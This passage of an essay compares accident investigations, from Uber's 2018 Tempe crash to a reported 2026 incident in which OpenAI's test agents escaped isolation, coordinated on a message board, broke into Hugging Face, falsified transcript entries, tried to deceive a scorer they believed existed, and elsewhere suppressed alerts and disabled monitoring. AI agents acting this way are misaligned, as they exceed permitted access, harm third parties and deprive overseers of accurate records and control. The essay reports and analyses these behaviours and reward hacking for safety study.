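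This inquiry was broader than most earlier ones in aviation and spaceflight, but its formal statement of probable cause does not mention the software's failure to recognise Herzberg. The statement lists Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's actions and Arizona's weak supervision as contributing factors, and mentions the driving system only as something the operator should have been watching. The misclassification appears in a separate finding, as a limitation that Uber had not adequately managed.

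### "A challenging task for any ADS"

The system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then as a vehicle again. The NTSB's main explanation is half a sentence long: "object identification is a challenging task for any ADS". It then turned to the safeguards that should have allowed for such errors.

Elsewhere the NTSB gave a different explanation, writing that the system never labelled her a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. That explains why the system would have had trouble predicting her path, but not why it got the label wrong, since the NTSB also said it could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks. The explanation would work if the map made the system less likely to apply that label away from crosswalks. The NTSB did not say whether the map had this effect.

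The NTSB mentioned machine learning once, in a remark that a developing technology is bound to produce errors, and never said which parts of Uber's system were learned. It used "training" only to mean the training of people. Neither its final report nor the *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical account on which much of the final report is based, describes the examples from which the system learned to tell a pedestrian from a bicycle. Neither gives an error rate or any test results for the labels.

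Several explanations are plausible. Uber's training examples may have included few people pushing bicycles, who look partly like pedestrians and partly like cyclists. The system may have learned to associate pedestrians with crosswalks because most of the pedestrians in its examples were there. Or the lidar may have received too little reflected light from a person at that distance for any classifier to do well. Each problem would need a different remedy, and more training examples would do little good if the sensor was at fault.

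The NTSB's timeline also leaves the cameras' role unclear. Uber's system was supposed to combine lidar, radar and camera data when it chose a label, but in the timeline every label after the first comes from the lidar. Herzberg becomes visible on the recording from the system's forward camera only about two seconds before impact, although an officer driving slowly along the same road a few nights later could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet. The cameras may have contributed nothing until it was too late, or the system may have given the lidar priority when the two disagreed.

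### What 50,000 trips could have shown

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained them to watch for this. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day on the stretch of road where Herzberg died, although a nearby event may have raised the number.

Uber's cameras recorded continuously, and its engineers regularly reviewed parts of the video. If Uber had kept enough of the recordings, it could have measured how often the system mislabelled people crossing the road. Suppose one trip in 100 had recorded such a crossing, giving 500 cases to run through the software. If the labels had kept changing in five of those cases, Herzberg's death would have followed a rare failure, whereas 250 would have meant that this was the system's normal behaviour. Uber's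 cars would then have been driving on public roads while recognising jaywalkers only about half the time.

This required no new science and would have shown the NTSB how serious the problem was, though not why the labels were wrong. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, told the Senate that he understood how hard it was to devise a "vision test" for automated driving (Sumwalt 2019, *Highly Automated Vehicles*). That difficulty is a good reason not to demand a national standard at once, but a weaker reason for not asking one company how its software had performed on its own recordings.

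By the standard applied to the earlier inquiries, this looks like a gap. Nothing in the NTSB's remit prevented it from asking, and Uber was giving it data on request. The NTSB may have asked and got nothing useful, but then we would expect it to have said so. When the ATSB could not find out why a Qantas air data unit had sent false readings, it published the explanations it had tested and how far it could rule each one out.

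### A replay by the company that built the car

Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties to the investigation under the NTSB's usual system. The group that examined the automation consisted of an NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff for self-driving cars and a technical adviser from Volvo. Uber supplied the summary of the recorded data and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of what the sensors had detected. The investigators built their timeline from these.

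The investigators had some independent evidence. They could compare the car's speed and movement with records from Volvo's equipment, and they watched the police test how far away a driver could see a pedestrian. But only Uber could explain how its software had arrived at a label.

Uber also ran the crash data through a version of its software from September 2018. It reported that the newer version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and started to brake more than four seconds before the original collision.

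It also raised the question the NTSB had not investigated. Most of the changes the NTSB described affected what the system did with a label, so they would not by themselves have changed "vehicle" to "pedestrian". The newer version also contained unspecified "other changes", and Uber had altered how the system combined data from its sensors. One of these presumably corrected the label, perhaps the new way of combining sensor data or a retrained classifier. Investigators could have found out which by adding the changes to the old software one at a time.

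The replay is also weak evidence about other pedestrians. By September, Uber's engineers had known about this crash for six months. A learned system can do well on a case its makers have studied, or trained it on, and still fail on a similar one. There is no evidence that Uber trained its software on the crash, but a fair test would have used many crossings the engineers had not worked on.

### The case for stopping there

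The NTSB exists to prevent future accidents, and it had a good argument for concentrating on safeguards, because any classifier will sometimes be wrong. A company that relies on correcting each misclassification after it has hurt somebody repeats AECL's mistake of repairing the Therac-25 one fault at a time. A second operator, an independent braking system or a rule that keeps the tracking history can protect a pedestrian however the software classifies her.

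Uber's car, a Volvo XC90, came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations of 20 versions of Herzberg's movement, the braking system prevented the collision in 17, mostly by giving her time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged a similar crossing on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

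Uber's software was also experimental. By the time the NTSB finished, Uber had replaced the version in the car, so a detailed study of its classifier might have been out of date when it was published, but the finding about safeguards applied to every company testing such cars.

Some engineers went further and doubted that labels should matter much. Driscoll (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested that a car needs only two categories: things it must not hit and things it can safely hit, such as blown snow or a plastic bag. On this view, Uber's mistake was to let the car's response depend on whether it classified Herzberg as a vehicle or a bicycle, since it should have avoided both.

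This is a sensible criticism of Uber's design, but telling a plastic bag from a person is also classification, and the false alarms come from it. Techdirt's *Report Suggests Rampant Negligence In Uber Self Driving Car Fatality* (2019) quotes an earlier press report in which unnamed sources said that Uber had tuned the software to react less to harmless objects and had gone too far. The claim is secondhand, and the NTSB reported no such tuning. But anyone who builds such a system has to choose how readily it dismisses objects, and an investigator would want to know what Uber chose.

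The argument from redundancy has a similar limit. Volvo's system also had to recognise a pedestrian before it would brake, and the simulation modelled its sensors as ideal, which left out the kind of difficulty that Uber's system had. Thatcham's test is better evidence because it used a real car. But Knight and Leveson found that separately built programs can fail on the same hard cases, and a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road may be a hard case for both systems.

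How much protection a backup gives also depends on how often the main system needs it. For crossings in which the car would hit someone if nothing intervened,

expected collisions = crossings × share mispredicted × share of those in which the backups fail.

If backups fail once in 100 times, then over 500 such crossings a system that mispredicts 1% of them would be expected to cause 0.05 collisions, and one that mispredicts half would be expected to cause 2.5. The same backups might be good enough for the first system and inadequate for the second. On the night of the crash, the main protection left was an operator who spent a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB could say that Uber had removed layers of protection, but without an error rate nobody could say how many layers the car needed.

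The NTSB was right to put the safeguards first. Examining the classifier would have supplemented that work.

### Learning from the crash, inside and outside Uber

Carl Macrae, who studies safety at the University of Nottingham, later reanalysed the crash from 48 public documents, including NTSB material, Uber's safety reviews and press investigations. He grouped the sources of risk as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to find out) and cultural. He calls this the SOTEC framework and describes it as provisional because it rests on a single case.

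Two of his patterns apply to the labels. "Hazard masking" means that a technical feature hides a danger, as happened when each new label erased Herzberg's tracking history. "Insensitivity to experience" means that an organisation fails to learn from what it keeps encountering. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers but did not design its software to account for them.

Macrae also used press reports about Uber that go beyond the NTSB's account. In the three weeks before the crash, the cars reportedly needed an operator to intervene every one to three miles. A few days before the crash, an Uber manager warned colleagues that the company was driving more than it could learn from, and recommended that it "not drive the cars more than is necessary". These reports depend partly on unnamed or disaffected employees. The intervention figure is also hard to reconcile with the NTSB's explanation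 that operators stop paying attention when automation rarely fails, although the system had not required this operator to do anything for the last 19 minutes of her trip.

Macrae wants investigators of such accidents to examine everything from "the technical design of machine learning models" to an organisation's culture. His own analysis of Uber's culture is much richer than the NTSB's. But he was limited to what others had published, so he could not examine the classifier's design and adds almost nothing about why it failed.

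His example from medicine shows what such an examination can find. Researchers had built a model to help decide which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit. It rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk, which is dangerously wrong. The model had correctly learned from its data that those patients did better, but close investigation revealed that this was because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved them. Nobody could have discovered this by reading the program, and an investigation that stopped at "predicting risk is a challenging task" would have missed it.

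Before the Tempe crash, the sociologist Jack Stilgoe had made a more general argument from the death of a Tesla driver in 2016. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars* (2018), he points out that the algorithms in such cars are still learning while the public is learning about the cars. He argues that governing the cars in the public interest means improving "social learning", which requires people outside the companies to engage with how the machines learn.

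Accident inquiries are one of the main ways societies do this. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that the NTSB's practice of drawing lessons from every crash is one reason flying has become so much safer. The practice works because airlines can read about each other's accidents and change their own procedures.

The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash taught other developers to keep an object's tracking history, monitor their operators and leave the emergency brakes on. It did not explain why Uber's classifier had failed to recognise a pedestrian, or why the September version could. Any explanation Uber's engineers had stayed within the company, so the 62 developers with permits in California had to find out for themselves whether their own cars would fail in the same way.

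## The 2026 Hugging Face attack: investigating agents that learned their behaviour

The NTSB said little about how Uber's classifier had learned to label objects. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the accident itself consisted of learned behaviour. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. These agents are programs in which a language model uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. No programmer had written a rule for them to attack anyone.

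No safety board investigated the attack. OpenAI examined it and invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their findings appeared in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### A test with impossible tasks

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves its success by retrieving secret data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

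OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. The agents got round both restrictions by misusing a shared software service that had undiscovered security flaws. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, running commands on its production servers and copying private data. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

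OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. On 20 July OpenAI's security staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, which was how OpenAI learned who the attacker was (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

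### Three investigators, six days on site

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates, 26 June to 13 July.

The investigators worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, and talked to nine OpenAI researchers. Each transcript recorded an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

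OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to describe the terms of the arrangement, and it stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private version had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others.

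The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. In that time they received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a second visit they checked this selection by taking messages from the board at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They could find the agent behind only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

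OpenAI then invited the investigators back a third time and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators could now match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent. If 5% of messages had come from agents outside the collection, a random sample of 100 would have matched this well only about 4% of the time. The final collection was therefore nearly complete for that board and those dates, although many individual transcripts had short gaps.

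METR did better than some of the earlier inquiries. It tested what OpenAI had given it and found most of the evidence missing, whereas NASA, by Barr's account, relied on a false statement about the Camry's memory that it could have tested. OpenAI also deserves some credit for supplying the rest when it could have held the investigators to two days.

### What the agents were after

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible, because the weakness an agent must use gives it no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) that no model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one, which is strong evidence that the test contributed to the attack.

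If at least 30% of the tasks are impossible, as the developers estimate, models cannot have solved 78% of the tasks in the intended way. Either the developers' estimate is too high, or OpenAI counted some flags that agents had obtained by other means. The second is possible, since OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had found its flag.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task and could have submitted it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had never set up such a check. According to METR, much of the agents' later work, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an effort to understand and deceive the scorer they believed existed.

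METR took the agents' motives from their written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what produced their behaviour. It had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records were for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

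OpenAI instead said that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR's account fits the evidence better, because the agents already had a way to produce the flags. But the two motives overlap, since a record of someone else's successful attempt might show both the solution and how the scorer had treated the attempt.

The difference affects what a company should do next. If agents are trying to get the answers, the company can guard the answers more closely. If they are trying to fool a checker, guarding the answers won't help, and telling them that somebody will read their transcripts may encourage them to tamper with the transcripts.

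Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had thought of alerting a human, but none of them did so.

### How the agents worked together

An agent stuck on an impossible task started the message board by asking others for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over 1,000 messages. A later agent with a larger computing budget took over the first one's notes and began assigning work. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received its assignments, directly or through other agents.

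That agent did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. The attack grew out of another agent's suggestion and became the main activity only after somebody found a way in on 11 July. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects. METR counted 533 agents active on the board during this period, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack.

Agents also developed rules for sharing resources and vetoing one another's plans. One asked permission to email a researcher about access to private data. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent dropped the idea. The rules worked less well when an agent with a riskier plan gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead.

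Some agents with little computing budget left ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but might help the other agents. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. This was emergent behaviour, as in the Flash Crash, but here investigators could read the agents' reasoning and trace a message from its author to its readers.

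### The questions OpenAI left out

METR had already published its ideas about what such an investigation should cover, which The Decoder summarised. The agreement with OpenAI left out three of those topics: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and might correct it. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, own investigation and planned remedies.

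METR's report therefore gives no grounds for calling the attack either a freak event or typical. Other evidence suggests a pattern. According to The Decoder, by May 2026 METR had reviewed internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of those agents had escaped from their test environments.

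Leaving training out of an investigation matters a great deal when the behaviour was learned. METR could explain how impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat and how the shared service led them to one another, but not why they kept going instead of giving up or reporting a broken task. The NTSB's Tempe investigation stopped at a similar point, but the NTSB chose that limit itself, whereas here the developer had agreed on the limit before the investigators saw the evidence.

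The period METR studied also covered only part of what happened. Agents had used an earlier message board, which OpenAI erased on 6 July when it rebuilt the shared service, and METR saw only one transcript from that period. On 19 July, six days after METR's window closed, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and, OpenAI reported, used it to regain control of the service. Someone who knew only about the days METR studied could easily attribute everything to one unusual model.

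### A model nobody could test

After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. METR could not run it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it prevented investigators from reproducing the model's behaviour.

With access to the model, investigators could have repeated the test and changed one condition at a time. For example, they could have told the agents that nobody would check how they found the flag, or removed the impossible tasks. Without access, they could show that agents with impossible tasks often turned to cheating, but could not measure how much any one condition had contributed. They also could not find out whether the model would attack somebody in a test unrelated to hacking.

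OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks outside systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products reduced the rate of attacks more than a hundredfold. OpenAI did not say which model it tested. Even that reduction might not have been enough, because it would still leave seven attackers out of 700, and in July a single agent found a way into Hugging Face that hundreds of others could use.

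OpenAI has kept the model in restricted storage, so a later inquiry could still run these experiments if OpenAI agreed or a court ordered it.

### Transcripts with false entries

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified entries, so the record of a command or its result did not match what had happened. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise. Many agents also wanted to erase earlier parts of their transcripts, but METR found none that succeeded.

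The true share is probably higher, because the automated search missed some false entries, including those of the agent that started the message board. The other 93% may also include falsifications too good to detect. METR thinks extensive hidden tampering is unlikely because it would expect to see some intermediate attempts. This is a reasonable argument, especially as the agents discussed their tricks so openly, but they still had a reason to change the transcripts and some ability to do so.

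OpenAI wrote that no tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate set of logs, but neither report explains this. METR did not see OpenAI's report before both reports were published. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had an accurate record all along.

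OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to edit it. METR saw no sign that they had edited it, but could not rule it out. For technical details of the break-in, METR also used a timeline from Hugging Face, whose records did not depend on OpenAI's. Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes did not have to consider whether MCAS had altered the flight recorder's data, because it could not write to the recorder.

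### Agents analysing agents

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words and parts of words), too many for three people to read in six days. The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the attackers had run on the same model.

These AI analysts made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had been too harsh, because the attacker had obtained approval from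 the message board.

METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. That doubt weakens METR's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, because the finding depends on the AI analysts having found few such attempts. It affects quoted messages and counts much less, because anyone at OpenAI can check the quotes and repeat the counts.

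An early AI search for deception missed the falsified entries, which were found only on the third visit. The AI's failure to find something is therefore weak evidence that it is absent, like the lack of any software trace in Toyota's cars. A second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check. But METR is probably right that it could not have studied so much material in the time without AI.

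### How training rewarded the behaviour

OpenAI's own report covers the subject that METR had to leave out. OpenAI trains its models partly with rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. A model that earns the reward in an unintended way is "reward hacking", and training may then strengthen that behaviour.

OpenAI found examples in the research model's training. One agent had to recreate a software library that it was not supposed to see. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post, but its tools couldn't do this. It took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time that way and was also rewarded.

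The message board also began in training. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the shared service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to answer them. OpenAI believes this grew out of training in which agents learned to work together through an official tool. When OpenAI searched the agents' past reasoning, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during training. Unauthorised communication had not become more frequent overall, but more serious cases had risen sharply.

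Nobody published this sort of explanation for Uber's classifier. OpenAI's account is plausible, but nobody outside the company has checked it. The graphs cover only parts of training runs that contributed to the model, and OpenAI removed some context about the model's training from METR's report. The behaviour may also have increased during training for reasons other than the rewards OpenAI identified. OpenAI could test this by training a similar model without those rewards.

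OpenAI called the attack an "outlier scenario" that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its own evidence makes those events look less rare. OpenAI had deliberately made the model persistent, and agents had been leaving one another notes for two months. The company also admitted that it could not easily keep broken tasks out of training at such a scale.

### Warnings before the attack

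Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the shared service to communicate and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

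On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service, and the next day staff discovered that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the weakness it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The incident response managers had not realised that agents were communicating with one another, although the staff on call had linked the message board to the test more than a week earlier. Leveson also found that one group lacked information another had in all five of the spacecraft losses she studied.

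OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. But its inquiry examined the AI system's history in more depth than the company's. OpenAI did not explain why the staff on call let the test continue, or why their finding did not reach the managers, and said it was still reviewing its procedures.

OpenAI is restricting its research systems' access to outside networks and has extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It wrote that the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This claim has the same weakness as Uber's replay of the Tempe crash with newer software, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July when it made it. Monitoring might still have worked well here, because the agents wrote plainly about what they were doing.

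### Was the investigation independent?

Critics called the investigation far too small and its scope too narrow. Some objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI had chosen the dates and approved the questions, and could remove text or decline to invite anyone next time. They wanted investigators with powers like those of the NTSB, which decides for itself what to ask and publish.

METR disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in. It wrote that this had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. It also argued that bringing in independent researchers early is very valuable, and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

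The results give METR's argument some support. The investigators arrived nine days after OpenAI realised what had happened, while its staff were still working out the details. They contradicted OpenAI on motive and found that some transcripts contained false entries. The public would probably have learned much less if the investigators had refused the terms. But the critics are right about what those terms prevented, and the excluded questions were the ones most likely to embarrass OpenAI. A standing agreement on access would at least settle the terms before a company knows what investigators might find.

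### What California's investigation added

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the company. He accuses it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means interfering with rights the whole community shares. He is seeking financial penalties, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders requiring the company to change its practices.

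The most important new information is the complaint's claim, reported by Xinhua, that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, at least 53 remained undisclosed. This bears directly on whether the attack was part of a pattern, which METR had no authority to investigate. The figures do not show how serious the other incidents were, or whether they involved the same kind of behaviour.

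The complaint also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and cited the technical and independent reports it had published as evidence of its openness.

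A lawsuit presents one side's case, but it may uncover evidence that a voluntary inquiry could not, as the Bookout trial did for Toyota's software.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's timeline partly supports this. By 5 July its staff knew that somebody had taken control of the shared service, and some had already linked misuse of it to ExploitGym. Another escape was therefore a foreseeable risk when the tests restarted two days later. It is less clear that anyone could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI has not said whether its staff knew this before July.

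## What the inquiries had in common, and which gaps carry over to learned systems

The table compares the ten cases and sorts each gap by whether investigators did not look for the fact, did not follow it up, or had no remit to ask.

| Case | Was the behaviour reproduced? | Who held the evidence | Where the inquiry stopped | What it missed | Who showed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Only at Tyler, by a hospital physicist and an operator | AECL, the maker | At one fault after another | Not followed up: similar reports from several hospitals | Leveson and Turner, 6 years after the last overdose |
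| Ariane 5 | Yes, on the ground | The board of inquiry | At the agreement to leave out the rocket's trajectory | Not followed up: why the partners agreed to this | Leveson, in the early 2000s |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | The file itself showed the error | NASA and the software's developers | At the wrong units and weak management | Apparently not looked for: how the conversion factor got lost | The developers, whose account Leveson reported in the early 2000s |
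| Mars Polar Lander | Nobody could confirm it | NASA, with no data from the descent | At a likely scenario and pressure on costs | Unexplained: why engineers did not repeat certain tests | Leveson, in the early 2000s |
| Toyota | Not by NASA; Barr later forced a similar failure | Toyota | At the lack of evidence for an electronic fault | Not looked for: what the car would do if a software task died | Barr, about 2 years after NASA's report |
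| Qantas Flight 72 | Not the false readings | The ATSB and the manufacturers | At an unknown trigger, after explaining the dives | No gap shown | Nobody |
| Flash Crash | No | Exchanges and rival trading firms | At a large sale and a shortage of buyers | Not looked for: Sarao's cancelled orders, probably a minor factor | A whistleblower and the CFTC, almost 5 years after the crash |
| 737 MAX, between the crashes | Partly, in simulators | Boeing and Indonesia's investigators | At Boeing's compliance with the rules | Not followed up: signs that crews would not respond as Boeing assumed | The NTSB, 11 months after the first crash |
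| Uber in Tempe | Only a replay on newer software, by Uber | Uber | At the safeguards around the classifier | Apparently not looked for: why the labels were wrong, and how often | Nobody has published the cause |
| Hugging Face | No, because OpenAI had locked the model away | OpenAI | At the conditions of the test | Outside the remit: how training produced the behaviour | OpenAI, in its own report at about the same time |

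An inquiry could reproduce a failure and still be incomplete. The Ariane board saw the failure repeat on the ground but did not explain an important decision. The ATSB never reproduced the Qantas aircraft's false readings, yet nobody has shown a gap in its report.

Most of the missing facts were obtainable. The Hugging Face inquiry was the only one whose terms clearly ruled out the question in the table. People filled several gaps once they gained access to documents or code, for example through lawsuits over the Therac-25 and Toyota's cars, or through Congress's power to demand Boeing's records.

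### Investigators find what they look for

Investigators' manuals may explain part of this pattern. In 2009 Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel compared what eight accident investigation manuals assumed about how accidents happen, which kinds of factor they covered, and how they organised the work. All eight used complex linear models. In these models, several causes and weakened safeguards may combine, but investigators still trace lines of cause and effect to the accident. The factors they covered were generally people, technology, organisation and information.

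The researchers concluded that "what you look for is what you find", because the causes in a report reflect the model the investigators started with. Each cause then typically becomes a problem to fix. If the model leaves out a kind of cause, investigators are unlikely to find it or recommend a remedy.

This was a study of manuals, so it cannot show that the same investigators would have found different causes with a different manual. *One event three investigation*, a healthcare study, starts from the hypothesis that bodies with different public functions may find different causes for the same event. Checking that hypothesis would test the idea more directly. The 737 MAX inquiries fit the hypothesis, but the bodies that ran them also had different powers, so their findings would probably have differed even if they had all looked for the same thing.

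Investigators may also be looking for the wrong kind of software problem. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop classified 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting them, and nine in ten came from aerospace. In 85% of the incidents, the software produced wrong output rather than stopping. Only 16% were traditional programming errors, such as race conditions or typing mistakes, and none came from a compiler or an operating system. In hindsight, extra code could have prevented 40% of the incidents, often by handling a situation that nobody had anticipated.

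Investigators who look for a crashed computer or a coding error will therefore find neither in most incidents like these. However, Prokop's figures depend on her teams' judgement. She counts the 737 MAX among nine "unknown unknowns", problems that a project could not have discovered beforehand with reasonable effort. The 737 MAX, at least, does not fit that description, because one of Boeing's engineers had asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS.

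Prokop also recorded where each error was. Code or logic accounted for 58%, stored data for 16%, sensor input for 15%, and commands for 11%. A learned system's parameters are stored data, so an error in them would presumably belong in the same category as the mistyped constant that ruined the Milstar launch. She advises validating stored data before use. An engineer could have compared the Milstar constant with its intended value, but nobody knows the correct value of any one parameter in a language model.

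### Reasonable beliefs that were false

Some beliefs that lead to accidents are reasonable until the accident happens. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) gives the example of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. A flight attendant died. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels so that a tear would open a single flap and stop. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them long before they reached that length.

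Boeing had tested this belief by pressurising and depressurising half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice as often as it expected in an aircraft's lifetime. The section developed no major cracks, but it was new, properly bonded and dry. On the Aloha aircraft, salt water had seeped between poorly bonded sheets of metal, and tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one more than 40 inches long.

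Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a technical assumption that proved false even though engineers had good reasons to hold it. Every test leaves out some features of the real world, and engineers can never be certain that those features are unimportant. Unlike Perrow's normal accidents, which depend on coincidences that are unlikely to happen twice, an epistemic accident is likely to happen again until somebody corrects the belief. Engineers can therefore learn a lot from an inquiry, even if no inquiry could have caught the error in advance.

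*Blaming Deadmen* (Kenny, 2014), an article about the inquiry into a 2003 railway accident near Sydney, argues that public inquiries usually blame a technical malfunction or an organisation's failure, and often do not recognise epistemic accidents. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) says that investigations routinely identify false but logical assumptions. Both can be right, because investigators may uncover a false belief and still treat it as somebody's mistake. For example, the NTSB explained how the cracks had caused Boeing's design to fail, but it also pointed to Aloha's "deficient" maintenance programme.

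Qantas Flight 72 is probably the closest to an epistemic accident among the cases in the table, because nobody had foreseen the sequence of false readings that its algorithm could not handle. Boeing's belief that pilots would respond correctly to MCAS does not qualify, at least after the Lion Air crash gave the company reason to doubt it. Downer makes a similar distinction about the nuclear plant at Fukushima, whose flood defences reflected the best seismology available when engineers designed them, but arguably not when the tsunami struck in 2011.

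Companies could easily misuse this idea to escape blame. Downer acknowledges the danger and offers no simple rule for deciding which accidents are blameless.

Learned systems will probably have more epistemic accidents. Downer expects them most often in innovative systems, where engineers have less theory and experience to rely on. A developer who tests a learned system must also assume that the test cases resemble what the system will encounter in use, and may have no theory for predicting which differences matter. Airliners became very safe partly because manufacturers kept their designs similar for decades, so a lesson from one crash still applied to later aircraft. Developers replace learned systems much faster, as Uber did while the NTSB was still investigating the Tempe crash.

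### Stopping at the defect

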